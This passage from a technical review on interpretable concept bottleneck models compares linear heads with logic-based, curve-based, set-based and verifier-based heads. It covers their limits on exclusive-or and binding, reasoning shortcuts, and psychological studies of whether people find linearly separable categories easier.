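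For a single image, a short list of the largest contributions may be enough. In a user study, people saw the seven most important terms and guessed which of two species the model had predicted. They were right 71% of the time when the list could include pairs, and 67% with single concepts only (one-sided p = 0.038). The advantage is small, and the analysis left out everyone who got the first question wrong. Still, the result suggests that including a few pairs need not make an explanation harder to use.

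### Products within and between objects

To link colours to shapes in a scene with several objects, the model has to multiply "red" by "cube" within each slot before pooling, as in the binding example. Multiplying the pooled counts doesn't work, because swapping two objects' colours leaves the counts unchanged.

Adding products of concepts within each object also lets a linear head determine whether "the cube is left of the sphere" is true, if there is exactly one of each. Multiplying each slot's "cube" value by its position and summing over the slots gives the cube's position. The same calculation with "sphere" gives the sphere's position, and the head can subtract the two.

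To compute "both objects have the same colour", the model has to multiply colour entries from different objects, as the inner product in a relational bottleneck does. Here, a program can compute the number of matching pairs from the pooled counts, because N red objects form N(N − 1)/2 red pairs.

Even with the right products, a linear head may also need counts converted to presence flags. For the CLEVR-Hans class "a large cube and a large cylinder", multiplying size and shape within each object and summing over objects gives the numbers of large cubes and large cylinders. A linear head on these counts fails because a scene with only two large cubes and a scene with only two large cylinders are both outside the class, but their counts average to one of each, which is inside it. If the model converts each count to a presence flag, the rule becomes an "and" of two flags, which a linear head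 can compute.

### Adding concepts for each object

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* adds concepts for individual objects in photographs without changing the linear head. The model works in four steps:

1. An object finder proposes boxes around possible objects. A filter removes boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain, as well as those that overlap heavily with a more certain box. It keeps at most k boxes.
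2. SpLiCE computes a row of concept scores for the whole image and one for each cropped box.
3. The model combines these rows into a single input.
4. A linear head computes the class.

The object finder and SpLiCE are already trained, so only the head has to learn.

The third step has several versions. *Concatenation* places the rows side by side, so seven crops and the whole image give the head eight times as many inputs. The other versions pool the rows, using each concept's *sum* of scores, its *maximum* score, the *count* of rows in which its score is not zero, or both the sum and the count. The whole image is one of the rows, so a single dog can add 2 to the "dog" count, one for the whole image and one for its crop.

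On COCOLogic, the linear head scored 58.8% with image-level concepts and 68.8% with the added object concepts. To check whether the gain came only from having more concepts, the researchers let the image-level model use as many active concepts as the object-level one, and it reached only 60.0%. The choice of object finder mattered more than the number of concepts. Mask R-CNN, which had learned to find the kinds of objects in the COCOLogic rules, gave the 68.8%, while the general-purpose finder SAM gave 62.4%. On SUN397, a set of photographs classified by type of scene, object concepts raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

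The table shows COCOLogic accuracy with Mask R-CNN for different values of k, the maximum number of crops.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 67.8% | 67.4% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Maximum | 64.3% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 67.0% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| Concatenation | 65.3% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 63.1% | 62.2% | 60.2% |
| Count | 67.4% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 61.6% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
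| Sum and count | 67.4% | 63.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.2% | 61.4% |

With the sum, a single crop accounts for nine of the ten points gained. One crop cannot show how several objects relate, so most of the improvement probably comes from detecting an important object more clearly. That would be consistent with COCOLogic, whose rules depend only on which kinds of objects are present. The best result was chosen from 30 settings, so it may slightly overstate the method's performance.

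Accuracy falls beyond three crops for the sum, the maximum and concatenation. The researchers suspect that the additional boxes contain false or duplicate detections, which are especially harmful when a rule excludes an object or limits the number of categories. The versions with counts get worse from the second crop on, and the researchers think the head overfits to the counts. But when the model had to list all the object categories in MSCOCO photographs, accuracy with the maximum kept rising up to ten crops.

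The method can therefore reveal objects that the whole-image scores miss, and its counts can distinguish two pelicans from one. It doesn't solve the binding problem, because it pools the scores before multiplying properties within each crop. Scenes with swapped colours still give the same sums, unless the vocabulary includes a phrase such as "red cube" and CLIP scores it correctly. The researchers acknowledge that pooling can hide which object a concept belongs to. Concatenation preserves this information, but by the averaging proof, a linear head can't use it for a permutation-invariant rule if the objects can appear in any order. A linear head also still can't compute exclusive-or or test for an exact number.

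On COCOLogic-V2, unreliable detection matters even more than these limits. Steinmann and colleagues gave the object-level model exactly the dataset's object names as its vocabulary, so no relevant name was missing. It still scored only about three points higher than the whole-image model on near-boundary images. Access to counts gave it little advantage on the four rules about numbers of objects, and the researchers attribute this to noise in the concept scores. Replacing its linear head with a multilayer perceptron barely changed near-boundary accuracy, although the same replacement helped greatly when the head received true object labels. Adding products to the noisy scores is therefore unlikely to help much until the model detects objects more reliably.

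## Heads that combine concepts and stay readable

A designer can let the head learn combinations of concepts instead of adding them by hand. A multilayer perceptron does this, but people cannot read a rule from its weights. Several research groups have therefore built nonlinear heads from readable parts, such as logical rules, curves for single concepts, or soft versions of "and" and "or".

The rule "exactly one of n flags is 1" is a good test of these heads. With two flags, it is exclusive-or. It can also express "both objects have the same colour". If a scene has two objects and the concept layer has a presence flag for each colour, the colours match when exactly one flag is 1.

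### Logical operations on pairs of concepts

In the model of Vemuri and colleagues, each unit of the logic layer computes soft versions of all 16 logical operations on its two concepts, a and b. The exclusive-or, for example, is a + b − 2ab. The unit learns a weight for each operation, and the 16 weights add up to 1. It multiplies each operation's result by its weight and outputs the largest product. A linear head then uses these outputs in place of the concepts.

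To read a unit, a user looks up its two concepts and the operation with the largest weight. This reading is accurate only if one operation dominates. Suppose a unit gives exclusive-or a weight of 0.6 and "or" a weight of 0.4. With one concept present, both operations return 1, so the output is 1. With both present, exclusive-or returns 0 but "or" returns 1, so the output is 0.4 instead of the 0 that a reader would expect.

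A single unit can express the exclusive-or of two flags. For "exactly one of n", a single layer needs a unit for every pair of flags. If no unit receives both the first and the second flag, then with all other flags at 0, the class score is the sum of one term for each of the two, which cannot express their exclusive-or for the same reason that a linear head cannot. Vemuri and colleagues pair the concepts at random, so a layer of 100 units would have a less than 2% chance of including any particular one of the 6,216 pairs of bird concepts. A second layer can combine the results of the first.

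The table shows validation accuracy with different heads.

| Head | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logic layer, 16 operations | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| Logic layer, 8 simpler operations | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

The full logic layer did best on all three datasets, but this doesn't prove that the classes follow logical rules. The eight simpler operations include "and", "or" and passing on a single concept, yet on birds they did much worse than the linear head. The number of operations seems to affect more than the head's ability to express an exclusive-or. When Vemuri and colleagues trained their head directly on the dataset's bird labels, it reached only 64%. The full model reached 81.1% from photographs, which suggests that its concept scores carry information the labels lack.

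The evidence is clearer for the computer-drawn scenes with known rules, where the model learned the exact rule for each class and made no errors. The four possible shapes form only six pairs, and each of the two logic layers has 15 units.

### Rules that change from image to image

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which generates a separate rule for each image and class. DCR gives each concept both a truth value from 0 to 1 and an embedding, a vector that can hold more information. One small network uses a concept's embedding to determine whether the rule requires the concept to be present or absent. Another determines whether the concept is relevant. DCR joins the relevant conditions with "and" and evaluates the rule using only the truth values.

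For "banana", the rule might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" irrelevant. If the truth values are 0.8 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "round", then "not round" has a value of 0.9. DCR computes "and" as the minimum, so the score for "banana" is 0.8.

One such rule cannot express an exclusive-or, but DCR can use "first and not second" for one image and "second and not first" for another. "Exactly one of n" takes n rules. Parity takes one rule for every combination in which an odd number of concepts are true, or 512 rules for ten concepts.

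To describe a whole class, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules from the training images and join them with "or". The combined rule can give a different answer from the model. For example, DCR might generate the rule "yellow" for a banana and "yellow and not round" for a lemon. The lemon is round, so DCR correctly rejects it as a banana. Joined with "or", however, the two rules reduce to "yellow", which would accept the lemon. The combined rule omits how the networks use the embeddings to select a rule for each image.

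*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) restricts the model to a fixed set of rules that it learns during training. In each rule, every concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant. For a new image, a neural network selects a rule, and the model evaluates it on the detected concepts. Experts can add their own rules or prevent a concept from taking one of these three roles.

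A fixed rulebook lets people check the model before they use it. If the only rules for a class are "c₁" and "c₁ and not c₂", the model can never predict that class without c₁, whichever rule it selects. A two-class linear head allows similar checks. For example, it can never predict "apple" when "blue" is present if the constant, the weight of "blue" and all positive weights of the other concepts add up to zero or less.

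The rulebook's weakness is that the selector takes the image itself as input and can bypass the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that it can give either answer, whatever the concepts are, with just three rules: "always yes", "every concept is present" and "every concept is absent". The selector picks the first rule to answer yes. To answer no, it picks the second if any concept is absent and the third if all are present.

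This lets the model match the accuracy of a network without a bottleneck, but Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the rules then explain nothing. To fix this, they favor rules that resemble the concepts of the images they apply to. They do this only for images in the class, so the model can still answer "no" because the selector chose a rule that was bound to fail.

### Curves for single concepts

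Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, replace each weight with a curve:

s(y) = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₖ(cₖ) + b

The method first fits *boosted trees*, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It then splits the trees' combined score into one curve per concept and keeps only the curves that affect the combined score most. The user can plot each curve to see how a concept's contribution changes with that concept's score. The method also allows terms for pairs of concepts, but the experiments leave them out.

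Without those terms, the curves add nothing for hard concepts, because they only rescale each concept's two values.

Counts are different because a curve for the number of blue shapes can rise from 0 to 1 and fall from 1 to 2, which expresses "exactly one blue shape". If two objects are each red or blue, a curve for the number of red objects that is high at 0 and 2 and low at 1 expresses "same colour". Training must let these curves both rise and fall, whereas Bénard and colleagues force a curve to go in one direction when the data suggest that trend.

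The experiments used CLIP similarities as concepts. Many curves were nearly flat at first, rose or fell sharply around some value, and then levelled off. The table compares the balanced accuracy of the curves with that of a sparse linear head, by the average number of concepts used per class.

| Images | 3 concepts, linear | 3 concepts, curves | 5 concepts, linear | 5 concepts, curves | 10 concepts, linear | 10 concepts, curves |
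|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 27.5% | 55.4% | 41.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Aerial scenes, 45 types | 67.3% | 81.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Birds, 200 species | 29.4% | 31.8% | 44.1% | 40.4% | 64.5% | 62.6% |

The curves help most when the head can use very few concepts. Part of this advantage may come from how the linear head selects concepts. It penalizes large weights, and a penalty strong enough to leave only three concepts per class also shrinks the remaining weights. Bénard and colleagues, by contrast, refit their own model after selecting its concepts. On birds, with about 30 images per species, the linear head did better with five or ten concepts.

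The curves also selected fewer irrelevant concepts. Bénard and colleagues added fake concepts whose scores mixed noise with the scores of real ones. With five concepts per class, the fake ones made up 42–78% of the concepts the linear head selected, depending on the dataset, but at most 24% of those the curves selected. The researchers note that the concept scores can still leak information about the class.

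### Trees over classes and trees over concepts

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) arrange the classes in a tree. At each branching point, weighted sums of a few concepts give the probability of each branch. To get the probability of a class, the model multiplies the probabilities along its path and adjusts the result by a learned factor. They report the same accuracy as ordinary concept bottleneck models, with fewer concepts per prediction. But every class has a single path, so with two classes the tree has one branching point and works as a linear head.

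An ordinary decision tree tests one concept at a time and can assign the same class to several endpoints. It can express the exclusive-or of two concepts with four endpoints, one for each combination. For parity, it has to test every concept on every path, because the last one can always change the answer. With n concepts, that takes 2ⁿ endpoints, or 1,024 for ten concepts.

### Soft "and" and "or" without negative weights

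CHOQOLATE, the model of Kazmierczak and colleagues, uses *Choquet integrals*, a method of combining criteria from decision theory. For two concepts, the formula is

v₁·a + v₂·b + v₃·min(a, b) + v₄·max(a, b)

where the four weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The minimum is a soft "and", since it is high only if both scores are high, and the maximum is a soft "or". With more concepts, the formula has a minimum and a maximum for every pair. One layer combines the concepts into eight intermediate nodes, and a second combines the nodes into class scores.

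Because no weight is negative, raising a concept can never lower a score in either layer. The score for an exclusive-or would have to rise when the first concept appears and fall when the second joins it, so no single score can express it. Adding a negated version of each concept, 1 − a and 1 − b, solves this:

½·min(a, 1 − b) + ½·min(1 − a, b)

This is ½ when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise.

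Competition between classes is another way to detect that exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose the class "exactly one" has the score max(a, b) and its rival has min(a, b). The first score is higher by 1 when exactly one concept is present. Otherwise the classes tie, because every score in this model is 0 when all concepts are absent and 1 when all are present. Another concept would have to break the tie in the rival's favor. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that such competition can also hide part of the explanation. For example, the model may predict "car" partly because no ears are visible, but its explanations can list only concepts that are present.

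The CHOQOLATE paper reports no test of the method on an exclusive-or. On four image datasets, CHOQOLATE ranked first or second in accuracy among methods limited to eight intermediate numbers. That limit is severe for the bird dataset, where CHOQOLATE classified 34.2% of images correctly and the best alternative classified 35.8%.

Non-negative weights make it easy to remove a concept, because no other term can have the opposite sign and offset it. In a dataset where the background often suggests the wrong type of bird, setting the weights of all background concepts to zero raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 46.5% to 68.3%, though that result varied by about ten points between runs. The number of weights grows quickly, because each node has one for each concept and two for each pair. With 226 bird concepts, that makes 51,076 weights per node, although training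 pushes most of them towards zero.

### Heads for unordered objects

When objects can appear in any slot, the head should give the same answer for every order. A design known as Deep Sets guarantees this by applying the same function φ to every slot, adding up the results, and applying a second function ρ to the totals:

f = ρ(φ(slot 1) + … + φ(slot n))

If both functions are linear, this is a linear head on pooled counts. With a nonlinear φ, the head can represent which properties belong to the same object. For example, φ could be ReLU(red + cube − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

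| Scene | Cube's slot | Sphere's slot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1, replaced by 0 | 1 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The pooled counts are the same in both scenes, but the totals differ because the nonlinear step comes before the addition. People can also read this unit, since its output is "red cube".

If positions range from 0 to 1, a similar unit, ReLU(position + cube − 1), equals the cube's position in the cube's slot and 0 in any other. A second unit does the same for the sphere. Summing each unit over the slots and subtracting the totals shows which object is further left.

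To test for an exact count, a head has to apply the nonlinear step after the addition. If N is the number of blue shapes, N − 2·ReLU(N − 1) gives 0, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for counts from 0 to 4, so only a count of 1 scores above a cutoff of 0.5. To test whether two objects have the same colour, ρ can add up ReLU(N − 1) over all colours, where N is now the number of objects of a given colour. The sum is 1 if the colours match and 0 if they differ.

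These units are readable because each has a known purpose. But training may spread a rule over dozens of units, none of which corresponds to a property people can name. The Set Transformer, which nearly solved CLEVR-Hans7, is even harder to read because each slot first collects information from the others in proportions that depend on their contents.

Another option is to compute concepts for pairs of objects, such as "left of", and pass those to a readable head. Relational concept bottleneck models follow this idea. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, so a person would have far more values to check.

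In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) connect related concepts, such as "fur" and "whiskers", in a graph and let their scores influence one another. They report average gains of 1–2% on eight datasets. The graph contains no objects, so it cannot recover which object has which property.

### Selecting concepts against an opponent

Turan and colleagues' Neural Concept Verifier limits which concepts the head receives, rather than making the head itself readable. It consists of three networks. A selector picks a few concepts that support the right class, an opponent picks the same number to mislead the classifier, and a nonlinear classifier either predicts the class from one selection at a time or abstains. After training, only the selector and the classifier are used.

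The opponent is meant to keep the selector and classifier from developing a secret code. The selector could learn to show "window" for every dog and "grass" for every cat, and the classifier could learn this code. The classifier would then be accurate, but the selected concepts would explain nothing. If some cat pictures also contain a window, the opponent can show "window" for one of them and make the classifier answer "dog". The classifier therefore has to rely on concepts that are hard for the opponent to misuse.

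*Completeness* is the probability that the classifier predicts the right class from the selector's concepts. *Soundness* is the probability that it either predicts the right class or declines to answer when given the opponent's concepts. Each selection contains 12 entries from the slots for CLEVR-Hans and 32 of 10,000 CLIP similarities for photographs.

| Dataset | Completeness | Soundness | Change from a nonlinear head that sees every concept |
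|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | 75.4% | 97.9% | −6.0 points |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 99.9% | −10.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 99.99% | −2.7 points |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.9% | 100% | +0.8 points |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.9% | 100% | +0.1 points |

Turan and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which their method beats the linear and nonlinear heads on COCOLogic by 17 and 5 points. But those heads received the sparser SpLiCE scores, while the verifier chose from all the CLIP similarities. The last column, which compares heads with the same inputs, suggests that on photographs the gain comes from richer inputs, and that limiting the classifier to 32 concepts lowers accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans, 12 entries are enough.

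The comparison with DCR is even less balanced, because Turan and colleagues ran DCR with an image network that had no pretraining. It scored 38.6% on COCOLogic and 51.8% on CIFAR-100, and it did not finish training on ImageNet in the available time. These results may reflect poor concept detection more than any weakness of DCR's rules.

High soundness means little without high completeness, because a classifier that always declines to answer is perfectly sound. An earlier version of the method, which selects pixels instead of concepts, had a soundness of 96.3% on CIFAR-100 but a completeness of only 15.3%. Soundness also depends on the opponent, since a stronger one might find misleading selections that the trained one missed.

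Rules that depend on a concept being absent cause another difficulty, because the classifier receives a zero for every concept outside the selection. If absent concepts are also zero, it cannot distinguish them from hidden ones. For the rule "a dog or a car, but not both", the opponent can take an image with both and hide the car. The classifier then receives the same input as for an image with only a dog, so it cannot be both complete and sound. Adding negated concepts, such as "no car", would solve this. CLIP similarities avoid the problem in principle because they are rarely exactly zero.

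### What the verifier's guarantee covers

The theory behind the method concerns *precision*. Take the concept values selected for one image and find all other images that share them. Precision is the average share of those images that agree with the first on whether they belong to a given class. If e_c and e_s are the completeness and soundness errors for that class, then

precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r·e_s / (1 − e_c + r·e_s/B)

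B measures how unequal the class sizes are. The number r is larger when the opponent is weak compared with the selector, or when features that look informative are spread very unevenly across the classes.

Suppose e_c is 2%, e_s is 1% and the classes are equally common, so B is 1. Precision is then at least 97% if r is 1, but the guarantee falls to 73% if r is 32. Turan and colleagues explain that r generally cannot be estimated from data and that two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP similarities, so they do not calculate the bound and treat the theory as motivation for the method.

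Even with a high bound, a user could not tell how the classifier combines the concepts, because the classifiers used (a perceptron for photographs and a Set Transformer for CLEVR-Hans) are both opaque. The user can see that a prediction used "cup" and "handle", but not whether it depended on both or would change if one were wrong.

Giving the classifier fewer concepts may help it avoid shortcuts. Turan and colleagues ran the same CLEVR-Hans shortcut tests on the verifier as on the other heads.

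| Training scenes without shortcuts | Hans3, verifier | Difference from ordinary nonlinear head | Hans7, verifier | Difference from ordinary nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | −0.8 | 92.2% | +1.5 |
| 1% | 97.1% | +2.3 | 94.7% | +2.0 |
| 5% | 98.9% | +2.8 | 96.2% | +1.1 |
| 20% | 98.8% | +0.7 | 97.7% | +0.7 |

The verifier had the clearest advantage when a few training scenes broke the misleading pattern. When no scenes broke it, the verifier did slightly worse than the ordinary head on CLEVR-Hans3, although the paper's text describes it as the best model there. These results make sense because the opponent can expose a shortcut only if some scenes contradict it.

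### Right classes from the wrong concepts

A head can also be readable and accurate while its concepts don't match their names. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem, called a *reasoning shortcut*, in models that reason with given rules. For example, a driving model that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time.

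In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to models that also learn the head. These models have many more shortcuts, or ways to get the right answer for the wrong reasons. In a small version of one task, they count 64 shortcuts with a fixed head and about 100,000 with a learned one.

The task is to decide whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum. The intended concepts are the digits themselves, but a model without concept labels can learn only whether each digit is odd. If the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one, the head can then simply subtract:

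| First digit | Second digit | Sum odd? | First odd − second odd | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | no | 0 | yes |
| odd | odd | no | 0 | yes |
| odd | even | yes | 1 | yes |
| even | odd | yes | −1 | no |

The full rule is an exclusive-or, but the three rows in the training data are linearly separable. A model can therefore fit them perfectly with the wrong concepts and a head that fails on the fourth row.

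Bortolotti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on these data and measured F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Without concept labels, the models scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing one. Labels for all concepts raised the score on the missing combination to 0.40. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the head directly on true concept values and classes. Even then, when they tested the head separately on true concepts from the missing combination, its F1 was 0.69 and varied widely between runs.

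Complete and accurate concept labels can train the detector to recognize each concept, but they don't determine how the head should handle combinations absent from the training data. If two concepts always occur together in training, the head can use either one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise concludes that a model can predict concepts accurately without learning the correct rule.

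Some tasks do not need concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues show that no shortcut exists if the model has to predict the sum of the two digits instead of whether the sum is odd. A concept bottleneck model trained only on the sums recovered the digits with an F1 of 0.99. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a task has no shortcuts at all if it has none of the simplest kind, in which each combination of true concepts always leads to the same predicted concepts and class. Most tasks offer no such guarantee. General remedies, such as training the model to reconstruct its input from the concepts, did not make the concepts more accurate.

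A linear head leaves less room for such errors when the true rule is linear. With two hard concepts, its scores always satisfy

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)

Suppose the rule is "and", and the training data contain every row except (0,0). A linear head that classifies the other three rows correctly must give (0,0) a negative score, which is correct. A flexible head could put that row in either class.

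For an exclusive-or, the same restriction guarantees a mistake. If (0,1) is missing from the training data and a linear head gets the other three rows right, the equation forces s(0,1) below zero, so the head answers "no" when the right answer is "yes". A flexible head might get the missing row right, but the data doesn't require it to.

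## Whether people find a weighted sum easier to follow than a rule

Designers accept the limits of a linear head because they expect people to understand it better than the alternatives. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Each weight shows what one concept contributes to a class.
2. The contributions add up to the class score.
3. People can therefore follow the decision.

The first step depends on what "contributes" means, the second is true by definition, and the third is a claim about people that only experiments can test.

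### Correlated concepts can reverse a weight

A weight shows how much the score changes when one concept changes and the others stay the same. Readers can easily mistake it for the concept's overall correlation with the class, which can have the opposite sign when concepts tend to occur together.

Take an invented set of 200 emails with two concepts:

| Asks for a password | Urges haste | Emails | Fraudulent |
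|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| yes | no | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| no | yes | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| no | no | 80 | 20 (25%) |

Of the 100 emails that urge haste, 62 are fraudulent, compared with 38 of the other 100. A head that receives only this concept gives it a weight of about +0.98. A head that receives both concepts fits all four rows exactly with the score

3.30 × (asks for a password) − 1.10 × (urges haste) − 1.10

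Urging haste now has a weight of −1.10, so it counts against fraud. Among emails that ask for a password, those that urge haste are less often fraudulent, and the same is true among emails that don't ask for one. Urging haste looks like a sign of fraud only because emails that do it usually also ask for a password. Someone could therefore understand the head correctly and still wrongly conclude from the weight that fraudsters avoid urging haste.

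If two concepts always occur together, the data cannot determine their separate weights. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all add 2 to the score when both concepts are present, so the predictions are identical. But if a user corrects only the first concept from present to absent, the score falls by 1, 2 or 5, depending on the weights.

With several classes, only the differences between a concept's weights affect the prediction, so even the sign of a single weight can be arbitrary. Suppose "striped" has a weight of 3 for zebras, 2 for tigers and −1 for horses. Subtracting 2.5 from all three gives 0.5, −0.5 and −3.5. Every class score for a striped animal falls by the same amount, so no prediction changes, but stripes now seem to count against tigers.

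The second step also needs a qualification, because contributions add up in the score but not in the probability. In the arthritis example, the bone spur's contribution of 1.8 raised the probability from 27% to 69%. If the sum without the spur were already 2.2, the same 1.8 would raise the probability only from 90% to 98%.

### From five concepts to thousands

A person can check the whole sum when there are five concepts, but when there are thousands, a display can show only part of it, and that part can be misleading. Suppose the five largest contributions each add 1 to a class score, while 1,000 others each subtract 0.01. The user sees five reasons for the class, but the total is 5 − 10 = −5. A display that also shows the sum of the hidden contributions would reveal the problem.

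Knab and colleagues write that a set of concepts has to be sufficient for the task but small enough for users to inspect. A sparse head is one way to reconcile the two. The usual training method adds a penalty to the class loss:

class loss + α · (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

Training now penalizes nonzero weights, so it sets a weight to exactly zero unless the concept improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. A larger α leaves fewer nonzero weights. If two concepts carry nearly the same information, the head may keep one and drop the other, so a weight of zero doesn't mean that the concept is unrelated to the class.

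There are several ways to count how many concepts a prediction uses:

- *Nonzero weights per class.* This is the simplest measure, and it is the same for every image. In Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model, it is 25 to 35.
- *Nonzero contributions for one image.* With hard concepts, absent ones contribute nothing, so this number can be much smaller. With CLIP similarities, which are rarely exactly zero, it is about the same as the first.
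- *Concepts that separate two classes.* To understand why the model chose one species over another, a user needs both lists of weights. Two lists of 35 can involve up to 70 concepts.

The first measure therefore understates the work of comparing classes and can overstate the work of reading a single score.

### Six rules over three features

In 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied which rules people find easy. They used eight figures, one for each combination of three features: square or triangle, black or white, and large or small. Each rule split the figures into two categories of four. There are only six such rules if versions that swap features or their values count as the same rule. Participants classified one figure at a time and learned after each answer whether it was right.

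That study had only six participants. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, using solid and dotted lines instead of colours. Each student learned two of the six rules, so 40 people learned each one. They continued until they made no mistakes in 32 consecutive trials or reached 400 trials. The table describes the rules using the features from the original study.

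| Type | Figures in the first category | Linearly separable? | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | yes | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | no | 3.2% |
| III | Squares, but the small white square trades places with the small black triangle | no | 6.1% |
| IV | Figures with at least two of "square", "black" and "large" | yes | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, but the small white square trades places with the small white triangle | no | 7.5% |
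| VI | Figures with an odd number of "square", "black" and "large" | no | 14.3% |

Type II is an exclusive-or, and Type IV is a *family resemblance* category, whose members share most of a set of typical features. Of the two, only Type IV is linearly separable, but people needed an average of 127 trials to master it, compared with 85 for Type II. Types III and V, which are not linearly separable, were about as hard as Type IV.

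Shepard and colleagues suggested that the exclusive-or is easier because people can ignore the third feature. The rule's length may also matter. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) report that a statistical model designed to favor short logical formulas ranks the six types in nearly the same order as people do.

### Separable categories with everything else equal

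Type II depends on two features and Type IV on three, so they differ in more than separability. In 1981, Medin and Schwanenflugel made a fairer comparison by matching separable and non-separable categories on how many features members shared with one another and with the other category. In their fourth experiment, 32 people classified photographs of faces by hair colour, hair length and smile. The group given separable categories averaged 39.5 errors and the other group 38, a difference well within chance.

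Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, point out that this is weak evidence for equal difficulty. Each group had only 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 mastered their categories. A person could get two thirds of the non-separable faces right by looking at a single feature, and the group that learned those faces was 65% accurate.

A repeat of the experiment used 270 students, simple shapes and more training. People who learned the non-separable categories were right 80.6% of the time during training, compared with 74.5% for the separable ones. In a final test without feedback, the scores were 92.3% and 83.8% respectively.

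This doesn't mean that people prefer non-separable categories as such. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, note that the non-separable categories in that experiment have a shorter logical description (length 5 instead of 8). In their own experiment, 120 students classified striped discs by the width and angle of the stripes, which varied continuously. When the categories were matched for expected difficulty, separability had no effect.

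### When family resemblance is easier

The advantage of exclusive-or depends on the features. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, used patterned squares whose differences were less obvious, such as a smooth or dotted texture. With three features, training accuracy was 71% for the exclusive-or and 72% for the family resemblance.

In a second experiment with five features, people did better with family resemblance when Kurtz removed the borderline cases and kept only figures with at least four of a category's five typical features.

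| Category | Accuracy during training | People who mastered it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 73% | 50% |
| Family resemblance, all cases | 68% | 11% |
| Family resemblance, clear cases only | 81% | 31% |

People made fewer mistakes on the clear family resemblance than on the exclusive-or, though the group that learned the family resemblance saw each figure twice as often. Learning the exclusive-or was closer to all or nothing, because people who found the rule made almost no further mistakes. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) also found signs that separability matters more when categories are larger and more distinct.

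Moreton (2015), in *The comparative study of inductive bias*, lists other conditions that shrink or reverse the advantage of exclusive-or, including giving no feedback, not telling people to look for a rule, and using features that are hard to put into words. In Moreton's own experiment with invented words, even people who looked for a rule did no better than chance on the exclusive-or. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, conclude that the original shapes are especially well suited to short verbal rules.

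Concept bottleneck models partly resemble both kinds of experiment. Their concepts have names, which makes verbal rules easier to form. But the models often use dozens of concepts, and the clear members of many natural categories have most of the category's typical features. A weighted sum may be close to how people already think about such categories.

### Using a model instead of learning a category

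Participants in these experiments had to discover the rule from examples, whereas someone auditing a model can see its rule or weights from the start. A rule such as "at least two of square, black and large" may take 127 trials to learn from examples, but people can apply it quickly once someone has explained it.

Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, found that telling people the best strategy helped them learn categories with a simple verbal rule, but not categories that required them to integrate several perceptual dimensions. The striped discs are of the second kind, because people have no common unit for comparing width with angle. A linear head is easier to use in this respect because it can show every contribution in the same unit.

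People probably find longer calculations harder to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures difficulty by the number of operations, on the hypothesis that more operations make people slower and less accurate. By this measure, adding up 30 contributions is much harder than following a decision tree with three tests per case. But a user who already knows the original score can work out the effect of changing one concept with a single addition, whereas in a tree the same change can lead to a different branch with new tests.

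Rules also become harder to use as they grow. In preliminary tests for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people used written rules to choose suitable recipes for an imaginary alien. The number of lines and the length of the rules' conclusions affected how long people took, but joining the parts with "and" rather than "or" made no significant difference.

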